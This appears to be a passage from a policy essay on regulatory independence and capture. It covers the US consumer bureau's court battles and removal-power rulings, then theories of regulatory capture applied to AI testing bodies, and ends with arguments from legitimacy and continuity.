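Lawmakers rebuilt the American and Japanese nuclear regulators to make them do their jobs better, whereas the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) shows how much a statute protects an agency when its own head wants it to do less. The bureau protects consumers in their dealings with banks, lenders and debt collectors. Since February 2025 its leaders have tried to dismiss most of its staff and have refused to request its operating funds. Judges have kept the bureau open, but it has lost about a third of its employees.

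### What Congress wrote in 2010

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. The act put it inside the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, but gave it a director of its own. The director serves a five-year term, and the act allowed the president to remove the director only on the same grounds as a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

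Most federal agencies need Congress to approve their funding every year. The CFPB's director instead decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, up to a legal cap, and the Federal Reserve must transfer it. Opponents in Congress therefore can't defund the bureau by blocking a budget. They have to pass a law, as they did in 2025 to cut the cap by almost half. The arrangement does little to protect the bureau from a director who doesn't want the money.

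The bureau's main duties under the act are to educate consumers, handle their complaints, publish research on financial markets, supervise companies and enforce the law against them, and issue rules. The act also requires particular offices, such as one for members of the armed forces. The bureau's work has returned more than $21 billion to consumers, according to *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), a press release from the Oregon Attorney General, who has sued to protect the bureau.

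### Stop-work orders, layoffs and lawsuits

President Trump dismissed the bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025. Within a week Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became acting director. He ordered staff to stop work, and the bureau fired its probationary employees and prepared to lay off about 90 percent of the remaining staff. Trump and Vought have said they want to close the bureau.

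The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the staff, sued that same month. In March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the case. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court While Retaining*, the injunction barred mass layoffs that would prevent the bureau from doing what Congress required. The bureau could dismiss people only for their own performance or misconduct, and it could not destroy its records.

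In April an appeals court loosened the order, allowing the bureau to lay off employees it had specifically assessed as unnecessary for its legal duties. Six days later officials sent layoff notices to nearly 1,500 people, which would have left about 200 employees. Jackson blocked the layoffs, and the appeals court soon restored the full ban.

Two of three appeal judges voted in August 2025 to throw out the injunction. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which kept the injunction in place, and 11 judges heard arguments in February 2026. A month later the administration asked permission to make a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026).

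The court refused on 19 June 2026 and sent the case back to Jackson so she could consider whether to change the injunction in light of the new plan. Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, reports that the court also rejected the administration's request to give her a 45-day deadline. The order did not settle whether the president's officials may shrink the bureau this far without Congress, and fifteen months after the injunction the staff still had only temporary protection.

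### Mandatory and discretionary duties

Congress usually writes "shall" when an agency must do something (a mandatory duty) and "may" when the agency can choose (a discretionary one). Under a 2004 Supreme Court decision, a judge can order an agency to take an action it has wrongly withheld only if the action is discrete and the law requires it. For example, a judge can order an agency to publish an overdue report, but not to protect consumers better.

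Even a mandatory duty leaves the director many choices.

| Duty | What the act requires | What the director can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Funding the bureau | The Federal Reserve must transfer what the director finds reasonably necessary | The amount, up to the cap |
| Handling complaints | A unit with a telephone number, a website and a database to collect, monitor and respond to complaints | How many people work there and how closely they examine each complaint |
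| Examining lenders that aren't banks | Reports and examinations "on a periodic basis" | How often to examine a company and which companies to examine first |
| Suing companies | Nothing in most cases, because the bureau "may" sue | Whether to bring, settle or drop a case |

The bureau received 3 million complaints in 2024. If all 556 employees in the 2026 plan worked only on complaints, each would have about 5,400 a year. Software can forward a complaint to the company concerned and record the reply, so a small staff could keep the system running. But they would have little time to check whether the replies were truthful or to notice that thousands of people were complaining about the same hidden fee.

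Examinations are even easier to reduce without openly breaking the law. Suppose 300 examiners can visit every large lender every two years. If a new director keeps only 50 of them, each lender can expect a visit every 12 years. The director could still call that "periodic", and because Congress didn't set a minimum frequency, a judge who disagreed would have to choose one.

Lawsuits have the least protection. In January 2025 the bureau sued Capital One, a large bank, for allegedly cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. It dropped the case the next month, under new leadership. The injunction protects the lawyers' jobs, but it doesn't require the bureau to pursue any particular case.

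### The refusal to request money

The most successful challenges to Vought concerned a single action, the bureau's announcement in November 2025 that it would stop requesting money from the Federal Reserve. Vought relied on an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The act requires the money to come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the office interpreted this to mean profits.

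For example, if the Federal Reserve took in $100 billion and paid out $110 billion in interest, it would have earned $100 billion on the usual reading, but on the office's reading it would have lost $10 billion and have nothing to give the bureau. The Federal Reserve's interest costs did exceed its income at the time, so the opinion would have left the bureau without its main source of funding.

Three federal judges have rejected this interpretation: Jackson in December 2025, Edward Davila in March 2026 and Ann Aiken in September 2026. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* reports Aiken's reasoning that people ordinarily use "earnings" to mean income before costs. She also found the office inconsistent, because it subtracted interest but not the Federal Reserve's other expenses. Finally, she reasoned that its reading would have made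 the bureau's budget depend on interest rates, which are unrelated to the bureau's workload.

Aiken also ruled that the acting director had to request the money. The act doesn't state this duty separately, but she inferred it from the instruction that the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" the amount the director determines, since the transfer can't happen unless he names an amount. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) notes that hers was the first of the three rulings to find that the refusal also violated the Constitution's separation of powers. By then the bureau had suspended the policy. Hill (2026) says in *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* that the policy had almost shut the bureau down in 2025.

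The duty to request money was relatively easy to enforce because the only question was whether one official had done a specific thing. But the director still decides how much the bureau needs. If he requested a tenth of its usual budget, his opponents would have to show that he hadn't honestly tried to work out what the bureau's duties cost.

### Whether a court can keep an agency able to work

The union's case raises a harder problem than the funding cases because the union is asking judges to protect the bureau's general ability to do its work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument In National Treasury Employees Union v* reports the administration's argument that managers decide staffing levels unless Congress sets a number. The administration also argued that the law lets judges review only an agency's final decisions, not a loose collection of internal instructions, and that employees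 should take complaints about dismissal to the government's employment tribunals.

The union replied that the stop-work orders, lack of money and mass dismissals together amounted to closing the bureau, which only Congress can do. An employment tribunal could reinstate individual employees but couldn't decide whether the president's officials may disable the whole agency. Several appeal judges pressed the administration on whether its argument had any limit. If a director could stop all work indefinitely without making a "final" decision, no court could review his actions.

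The union's argument is strongest against the original plan. In April 2025 officials claimed that about 200 people could perform the bureau's legal duties. A year later they proposed keeping 556 for the same work. They may have raised the number partly out of caution after losing in court, but it is hard to believe the first figure came from a careful assessment.

The revised plan is harder to judge. It keeps staff for supervision, enforcement, complaints, rules and research, and Congress never said how many each needs. Judges aren't well placed to choose between 556 employees and 800. They could instead require the bureau to explain how the staff it planned to keep would perform each mandatory duty, and check whether the explanation was believable. This would let them reject an unexplained figure without managing the bureau themselves.

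A more specific statute would help. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from "substantially" reducing the functions of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Susan Illston found that a plan to halve FEMA's staff broke this law, and wrote that the 50 percent figure seemed "pulled from thin air". Department officials had ordered the plan over the objections of FEMA supervisors, although the law leaves staffing decisions to FEMA.

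The FEMA rule gave Illston a standard for judging a cut, which the Dodd-Frank Act does not give Jackson. But the rule is designed to protect FEMA from its parent department, so it would be less useful if FEMA's own head wanted the cut, as Vought did at the bureau. Its protection also came too late for many employees. FEMA never fully carried out the plan, but thousands of people had already left, and Illston had not yet decided on a remedy.

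### Who can dismiss the head of an agency

Vought could take over in February 2025 because the courts had already struck down the director's protection from removal. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had governed such protection for most of the previous century. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his back pay and won. The Supreme Court held that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from removal. It reasoned that their work mainly resembled that of a legislature or a court and that they held none of the president's executive power.

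In *Seila Law* (2020) the Court refused to extend this rule to the CFPB, because a single director led it instead of a commission. The justices struck out the director's removal protection and left the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act in force, so the bureau survived, but any president could now replace its director. With valid protection, Chopra could have stayed until about October 2026. But removal protection helps whoever holds the job, including someone hostile to the agency's work. It would also have kept a Trump appointee in charge of the bureau under President Biden, who obtained her resignation on his first day in office.

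The U.S. Supreme Court went much further on 29 June 2026, when six justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the removal protection for FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities, without accusing them of any of the faults listed in the law. The justices overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except the observation that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" may not need to follow the general rule.

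Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so voters can hold him responsible for how the government uses it. He can't be responsible for officials he can't dismiss. Roberts found support in the first Congress, which in 1789 accepted that the president could remove the heads of the first departments. The FTC clearly uses executive power today, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Roberts also doubted that protecting an agency from the president takes politics out of it, since this tends to make the agency more dependent on Congress.

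Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials and leaves the matter to Congress and the president. In her view, accountability to the president is valuable, but so are continuity and impartiality, and politicians are better placed than judges to balance them. Congress had relied on the 1935 decision for 90 years. She also pointed out that removal protection supports other safeguards. For instance, a law may reserve seats for both parties, but a president can now empty the other party's seats. Only two commissioners remained at the FTC.

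The majority left several matters open:

- It did not define the limits of executive power. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to make laws.
- It did not extend its ruling to the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court kept Lisa Cook in her post as a Federal Reserve governor while she challenges her dismissal, according to Ballotpedia.
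- It did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court.
- It did not rule on ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the Court's broad language could give the president more power to dismiss them, although earlier decisions still protect them.

The ruling makes it very unlikely that Congress could restore protection to the consumer bureau by putting a commission in charge, because the bureau has much the same powers as the FTC. Sotomayor also listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that will probably lose their independence. A body that examined AI models and reported to Congress might have a better claim to protection, since it would only investigate and inform. But no court has tested this, and the claim would weaken if the body could also block a model's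 release.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the power the president would gain. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed the president couldn't direct them. The president now can, and could veto any bill to take those powers back. Anyone designing a new safety regulator would therefore have to consider how a hostile president might use each of its powers.

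### Duties that survive only on paper

The lawsuits over the bureau have mostly stopped large, visible acts, but smaller losses have been harder to prevent. Its staff fell from 1,723 to 1,174 by March 2026, even though the injunction banned mass layoffs for most of that time. In May the bureau said it would reassign all its employees to Washington, which Cai expected would drive many to resign. A judge can't easily stop an experienced examiner from taking another job, or make a director replace her with someone equally skilled.

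The director's post can also stay unfilled. Dodd-Frank requires the Senate to confirm the director, but Vought was still running the bureau as acting director in June 2026, sixteen months after he arrived. That month Trump nominated a vocal critic of the bureau for the permanent job. Senate confirmation exposes a nominee to more public scrutiny, but it doesn't guarantee a director who believes in the agency's work.

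The bureau also needed people who could go to court for it. Federal judges generally hear a case only if the party suing has suffered a specific harm. The union could point to lost jobs, and the states could show that they used the bureau's complaint data to protect their own residents. If an agency works to prevent rare disasters, it may be hard to find anyone who can prove such a harm before one happens. The US testing centre for AI has no statute of its own for a judge to enforce, which is an even more basic problem.

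Congress can make it harder for an agency to stop reporting by requiring it to publish a named report by a fixed date, a duty specific enough for a judge to enforce. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, requires the bureau's director to report to Congress on consumer complaints by 31 March every year. But a hostile director could meet that deadline with a few pages of totals that omit which companies people complained about and whether anyone investigated.

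## Telling capture from a lawful change of policy

Governments may lawfully adopt policies that companies like, so a decision that helps an industry doesn't by itself prove capture. Anyone who alleges capture also has to show what the industry did to cause the decision. That is hard to do, and much of the older research on capture skipped this step.

### Who gains from a rule

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and he supported this claim by examining what companies gain from it. A company may prefer a rule that keeps out new competitors over a cash subsidy, because it would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

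His most detailed example was limits on truck weight, which every US state had by the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and could compete with the trains.

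Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers built the idea on it. Many of them also copied its method of inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule helps somebody, so a search for winners will almost always find one.

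Inferring capture from who benefits from a decision can mislead. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established stations, which gained from having fewer competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a re-examination of the case that found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Listeners and manufacturers had also wanted the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

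### Three things to prove

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture:

- a defensible account of the public interest, clear enough that someone could show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry that was meant to produce the shift, and that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

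Suppose a government office stops testing whether AI models can help someone make a toxin. A critic who calls this capture might first argue that testing before release makes the public safer, since nobody can recall a model once its files are public. An opponent could answer with evidence that the tests don't predict real danger. The critic then has to show that the tests really stopped and that companies benefited, perhaps by releasing models a month earlier. Finally, the critic needs evidence that companies brought about the change, such as a letter asking for it and a record of officials acting on that request. Without such evidence, the minister may have ended the tests simply to save money.

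A motive for capture is not enough to prove that capture happened. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' new regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views and would protect them from harsher laws. Historians have often quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer expected.

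Few cases meet the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest in the United States, but they find the proof of industry action incomplete. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common error.

### The price of silence

In 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model of how a company might buy an overseer's silence. In their model, a legislature employs an overseer to find out something about a company, such as its true costs. The overseer sometimes obtains proof, which he can hide but can't forge. If he reports it, the company loses money, so the company is willing to pay him to say he found nothing.

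The overseer reports honestly only if

R > k × L

where R is what he gains by reporting, L is what the company would lose from the report, and k is the share of the company's spending that reaches him as a benefit. The value of k lies between 0 and 1. It is usually well below 1 because open bribery is a crime, and indirect favours, such as the prospect of a job, are worth less to the overseer than they cost the company.

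For example, an official might discover a fault that would delay a product and cost its maker $800,000. If a quarter of what the company spends on favours benefits him, he can gain up to $200,000 by staying silent. If an honest report would bring him only $50,000 in pay and reputation, he has a financial reason not to make one. A rule that stops him from working for the company later might cut that share to 5%. He could then gain at most $40,000 from silence, which is less than he would gain from an honest report.

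Such a rule can fail when the stakes are high. If the delay would cost $100 million, the same k of 0.05 makes silence worth $5 million, which is more than a civil service career can offer. Laffont and Tirole concluded that a legislature worried about capture should reduce what companies stand to gain or lose from the overseer's report. They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed. AI companies are often in that position, since a testing body's main product is information.

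Companies can also use threats. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which an official wants to serve the public but fears that a company will retaliate through politicians or the courts. A company that gives a testing body voluntary access can threaten to withdraw it. The threat lowers R, the reward for honesty, and the company gives up very little by making it.

### Money and belief

Laffont and Tirole's overseer, who knows that he is hiding something, is an example of material capture, which works through an official's own interests. In cultural capture, the official sincerely shares the industry's views. Kwak (2013), in the *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, argues that cultural capture can produce the same decisions without any corruption.

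According to the online economics publication ProMarket, Kwak believes that regulators adopt a position more readily when it comes from people they see as part of their own group or as having high status, and he has also emphasised the influence of social networks. The inspectors in Lake Charles who thought of themselves as "all oil industry" fit this description. AI testers may be vulnerable too, because many trained with the people whose models they examine and may want their respect.

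Kwak's main difficulty was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". Carpenter and Moss deal with this by applying the same three requirements to beliefs. If companies funded fellowships to persuade future officials that testing is wasteful, and this harmed the public, it could count as capture. It would not be capture if an official reached the same opinion by reading failed test results, even if some people disliked that opinion.

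### Strong and weak capture

An agency that companies influence may still do more good than harm. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced.

Suppose an inspectorate prevents $100 million of damage a year and costs $40 million to run and comply with. If the industry's influence reduces the benefit by $20 million, the public still gains $40 million, and the capture is weak. If it reduces the benefit by $70 million, the public loses $10 million, and the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter found little credible evidence of strong capture and suspect that it is rare.

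It also matters whether companies are pushing for more regulation or less. Stigler worried mainly about companies that used rules to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter believe that companies now more often try to weaken rules or their enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. Abolishing a regulator weakened in this way would give the industry what it wanted. Moss and Carpenter therefore suggest replacing such a regulator in severe cases, as the United States did with its offshore drilling agency after Deepwater Horizon and France did with its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

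### Evidence from AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, 2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried most that companies' influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The table lists the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

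| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and access | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for leading companies | 7 |
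| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

These counts record what informed people believed in 2024. They don't measure how often companies used each channel or whether doing so changed any policy. The interviews took place before the US testing centre received its new duties in 2025, so they can't explain that change.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. This would be a form of corrosive capture, since a voluntary standard costs a company less than a law.

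Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial written comments that companies and others had sent to US agencies about 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, then counted the sources each comment cited. If businesses were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did.

Among comments of equal length, those from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Organisations of every kind cited their own work, and 38 commenters accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

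This is fairly good evidence against capture through public comments, but weak evidence against capture through private meetings, lobbying or testimony to Congress. A company can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an official may find that description more useful than a long list of papers. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether any comment changed a policy.

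Research on other US regulations is mixed on how much comments affect rules. Tran and colleagues describe studies in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But they cite an analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may mention a company's argument only to protect itself in court. Proving capture would require tracing one policy from a company's request to an official's decision, which is not possible with either the interviews or the comment counts.

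### Four cases compared

The table applies the three requirements to four institutions. "Proved" means documents or an official inquiry support the point well, "suggested" means some evidence supports it but another explanation is still plausible, and "missing" means no good public evidence supports it.

| Institution | Account of the public interest | Shift towards industry | Industry action that caused the shift |
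|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Suggested: early tests with public results are a sound aim, but officials can argue that security requires secrecy | Suggested: the centre has narrower duties and has stopped publishing, but it still tests models | Missing: security officials ordered the halt in publication, and OpenAI lobbied for a stronger centre |
| OpenAI's safety teams | Suggested: OpenAI's mission and safety rules supply a standard, but the company wrote them | Suggested: OpenAI closed three teams, but it later delayed two models | Proved: management made the changes, though it was directing its own staff |
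| US offshore drilling regulator before 2010 | Proved: the agency's duties included enforcing safety rules and collecting the government's full share of income | Suggested: staff changed oil contracts without clear criteria, and one inspector wrote of sparing his friends | Suggested: companies gave gifts and hired an inspector, but prosecutors brought no charges over the inspectors' conduct |
| Japan's old nuclear agency | Proved: the agency existed to keep reactors safe | Proved: it let a power company postpone earthquake checks and did not order protection against a known tsunami risk | Proved: power companies lobbied against binding rules on severe accidents, and regulators left the matter to voluntary action |

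Japan is the clearest case because its investigators could compel the companies and the regulators to hand over documents.

The evidence suggests capture in certain offices of the offshore regulator more than in the whole agency. Christopher Carrigan, whose research Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that voters and elected legislators also applied pressure in favour of the oil industry. The agency was therefore partly doing what Congress wanted when it sold many leases.

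The three requirements aren't useful for OpenAI's row because they are meant for an overseer outside the industry. A critic of the closures would do better to argue that OpenAI broke a promise or ignored a legal duty.

The verdict on the US testing centre could change. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, says the centre's 2025 duties put innovation first, which supports the claim of a shift. A message in which a company asked officials to stop the reports would provide some of the missing evidence, but it may be hard to find because the government has withheld documents about its testing framework.

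### Capture and political control

Elected governments can have their own reasons for changing policy in an industry's favour. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters approve is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that starts inside an agency. A party that promises fewer safety tests, wins an election and keeps its promise may be making a serious mistake, but it told the public beforehand what it would do.

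A lawful decision can still result from capture, because an industry can influence legislators and ministers as well as regulators. It helps to know who first proposed a change, what reasons they gave at the time, and whether officials would have made the change without pressure from companies. On the available accounts, political control describes what happened to the US testing centre better than capture does.

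Researchers can sometimes use statistics to separate the industry's influence from that of political appointees. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer of how the US mine safety agency responded to accidents. After accounting for the industry's influence, Gordon and Hafer found that the agency's political appointees measurably affected enforcement. Public attention to mine safety also mattered. A critic who looked only at weaker enforcement under a new president might have blamed the mining companies for a choice the president's appointees had made.

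Political leaders and industry can also both shape the same decision. A minister who wants faster growth might ask companies which tests to drop, then drop the ones they name despite his scientists' objections. The decision to have fewer tests would be political, but the choice of which tests to drop might reflect capture. Japan's former nuclear agency faced similar pressure from both its ministry and power companies.

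### When "capture" means disagreement

Sceptics argue, with some justification, that people say "capture" when they have lost a policy argument. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea".

Under the three requirements, an accuser has to name a specific change and a specific action by the industry. The requirements can't settle every dispute about the public interest. One person may think slower AI development would save lives, while another thinks it would delay cures. If that is their whole disagreement, evidence of lobbying won't resolve it, and they should argue about the policy itself.

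The standard also favours those accused of capture when the evidence is secret. Carpenter and Moss wrote for scholars, who can wait for archives to open, but a legislature may have to act sooner. It could reasonably demand documents or an audit on suggestive evidence, but require much stronger proof before closing an institution or dismissing its staff.

### Safety rules that help large companies

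Safety rules can protect established companies even when they protect the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank Act's banking rules led many smaller banks to leave the market. Dickinson expects laws written specifically for AI to entrench the largest technology companies in the same way.

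An advantage for large companies suggests capture but doesn't prove it. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to a US limit on cotton dust once they had met it. He inferred that they valued the rule because its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, public support for the rule or the difficulty of changing American law could explain the same behaviour.

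OpenAI's requests for a stronger testing centre in the United States and a central role for the British institute could have either motive. The details of a proposed rule are more informative than the company's reasons for supporting it. A rule requiring a $20 million audit of every model, however harmless, would mainly burden universities and small companies, while one that applied only to models with a dangerous ability would mostly affect the leading companies, including those that had asked for it.

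### Whether private regulators would do better

Some critics conclude that companies will capture any central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government license several private bodies instead. An AI company could choose to have one of them certify its safety practices in return for protection from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition among these bodies might produce better tests, and no single office would be worth capturing.

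Moss and Carpenter find that capture varies greatly between agencies and that courts, the press and open procedures often limit it. Japan's new nuclear regulator, for example, has resisted pressure from power companies and politicians.

Private regulators may also be easier to influence. If a company pays its regulator openly and can switch to another, nearly all the money it offers for leniency reaches the regulator, so k in Laffont and Tirole's inequality is close to 1.

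Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a mathematical model to study what happens when the government adds its own payments. In the first of the two schemes they compared, the government pays a private regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. If good tests deter every company, the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing for its effort. A lazy regulator saves the cost of good tests, so the market fills with lazy regulators.

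Under the second scheme, the government pays the regulator unless it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have found. Bova and colleagues found that this can make good testing worthwhile. In their model, the scheme also balanced safety against excessive regulation better than direct government control did when the risks were uncertain.

However, the second scheme works only if the government can tell when a private regulator has missed something, which requires skilled public testers with access to the models. Bova and colleagues also assume a government that sets the payments from outside the market, so their model doesn't show what happens if companies capture that government. The licensing plan has the same weakness, because companies could lobby over which private bodies gain or lose a licence.

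## Arguments from legitimacy and continuity

Proof that an institution is captured does not settle whether to keep it. Closing a weakly captured regulator may harm the public more than repairing it would, and a body that no company influences may still work so badly that it needs replacing. People who want to keep an institution often appeal to continuity, the value of leaving existing duties and working relationships in place. Both they and those who want to replace it appeal to legitimacy, roughly an institution's right to have others accept its decisions.

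### Two accounts of legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard of legitimacy for international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It defines a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule. Such an institution may make rules and try to get people to comply, and those people have a reason to comply even with rules they dislike, as club members do when they have agreed to follow the club's rules. The paper distinguishes this from a second sense of legitimacy, in which people merely believe that an institution has the right to rule.

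Critics of a legitimate but flawed institution should try to reform it before rejecting it. Buchanan and Keohane judge legitimacy by three main criteria:

- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do much better without excessive costs of changing over.
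- It has integrity, meaning that its conduct does not depart badly and repeatedly from its own procedures and goals.

An institution's claim grows stronger as it meets more of these criteria. One that fails a criterion may still deserve support if it can correct the fault and nothing better is available. Since outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the criteria, Buchanan and Keohane also look at its openness. They presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information people need to judge it.

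Most AI testing bodies can't give companies orders, so they don't rule anyone. But Buchanan and Keohane also ask whether outsiders should support an institution, or at least not interfere with it, and that question applies to a testing body. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, so it was not meant only for global organisations.

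Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) distinguishes two ways to justify a government's decisions: input legitimacy, which comes from participation, when decisions reflect what the people want, and output legitimacy, which comes from results, when decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals can't solve alone. Scharpf doesn't think a majority's wishes are enough, because a majority can harm a minority. Democracies therefore add individual rights, independent courts and other checks. In a later essay in German, Scharpf wrote that he would now give results priority over participation.

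Arguments from legitimacy can appeal to public participation or to an institution's results, and these can conflict. If voters elect a party that promised to close a useful testing office, the vote supports closing the office even though its results are a reason to keep it.

### Four arguments for keeping an institution

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Legal continuity | A lawful duty binds until someone with authority changes it. A new leader or name does not change any duty by itself. | The institution must continue to perform its existing duties. |
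| Reliance | Companies and foreign partners made costly plans around the institution's commitments. Upsetting those plans without good reason is unfair. | Reformers should leave the commitments in place. |
| Expertise | Good testing depends on skills and records that take years to build. Closing the institution would scatter them. | Reformers should keep the institution. |
| Restraint | If one government purges its predecessor's appointees, the next will do the same. Repeated purges ruin the institution. | A new government should leave the old appointees in place. |

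The legal philosopher John Finnis defended the first premise of the legal argument in his 1973 essay "Revolutions and Continuity of Law". He was responding to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that a revolution ends the whole legal order it overthrows. On Kelsen's view, an old law against theft survives only because the new regime adopts it. Finnis argued that a valid law stays valid until it expires or someone repeals it under the rules in force at the time. In his view a legal system continues because the society it orders continues.

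Finnis (2011) recalls that courts relied on Kelsen after coups that had left the judges in their posts. Kirkby writes in *Inventing Necessity* that Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, in Pakistan's *Dosso* case, turned Kelsen's analysis into a practical test under which a revolution creates a new legal order if it is effective. This test is dangerous because it rewards whoever succeeds in breaking the law. Something similar can happen in an agency when a director neglects a duty for so long that everyone treats it as abolished. On Finnis's principle, the duty still exists and the next director has to perform it.

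Finnis's principle is hardest to apply when a revolution has removed the rules for changing the law. McIntosh's reply to Finnis, *Continuity and Discontinuity of Law*, begins with the 1979 coup in Grenada, whose leaders suspended the constitution and governed by proclamation. A new president or minister normally takes office under an intact constitution, so it is much easier to establish who can change an agency's duties.

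The legal argument works well for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its acting director opposed its work and stopped requesting money, but three judges held that his arrival had not changed the meaning of the funding law. The argument works much less well for the US testing centre, because the commerce secretary had authority over the centre's duties and used it to change them. A future director who wanted the old duties back would also have to carry out the duties assigned in 2025, such as opposing foreign regulation, until someone with authority removed them.

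Japan's nuclear companies had a strong factual case that they had relied on the old rules, since they had built reactors under licences from the old regulators and then had to qualify again under new standards. But the old standards were lax partly because the industry had lobbied to keep them that way. A company that helped to obtain a lenient rule has a weaker claim than one that merely followed it, and neither can fairly expect the rule to last forever. Reliance is a better argument for giving companies notice and time to adapt than for keeping the rule. A foreign testing institute has a stronger claim than these power companies because it had no part in weakening its partner. It can reasonably ask for warning before joint work ends and for continued protection of any secrets it shared.

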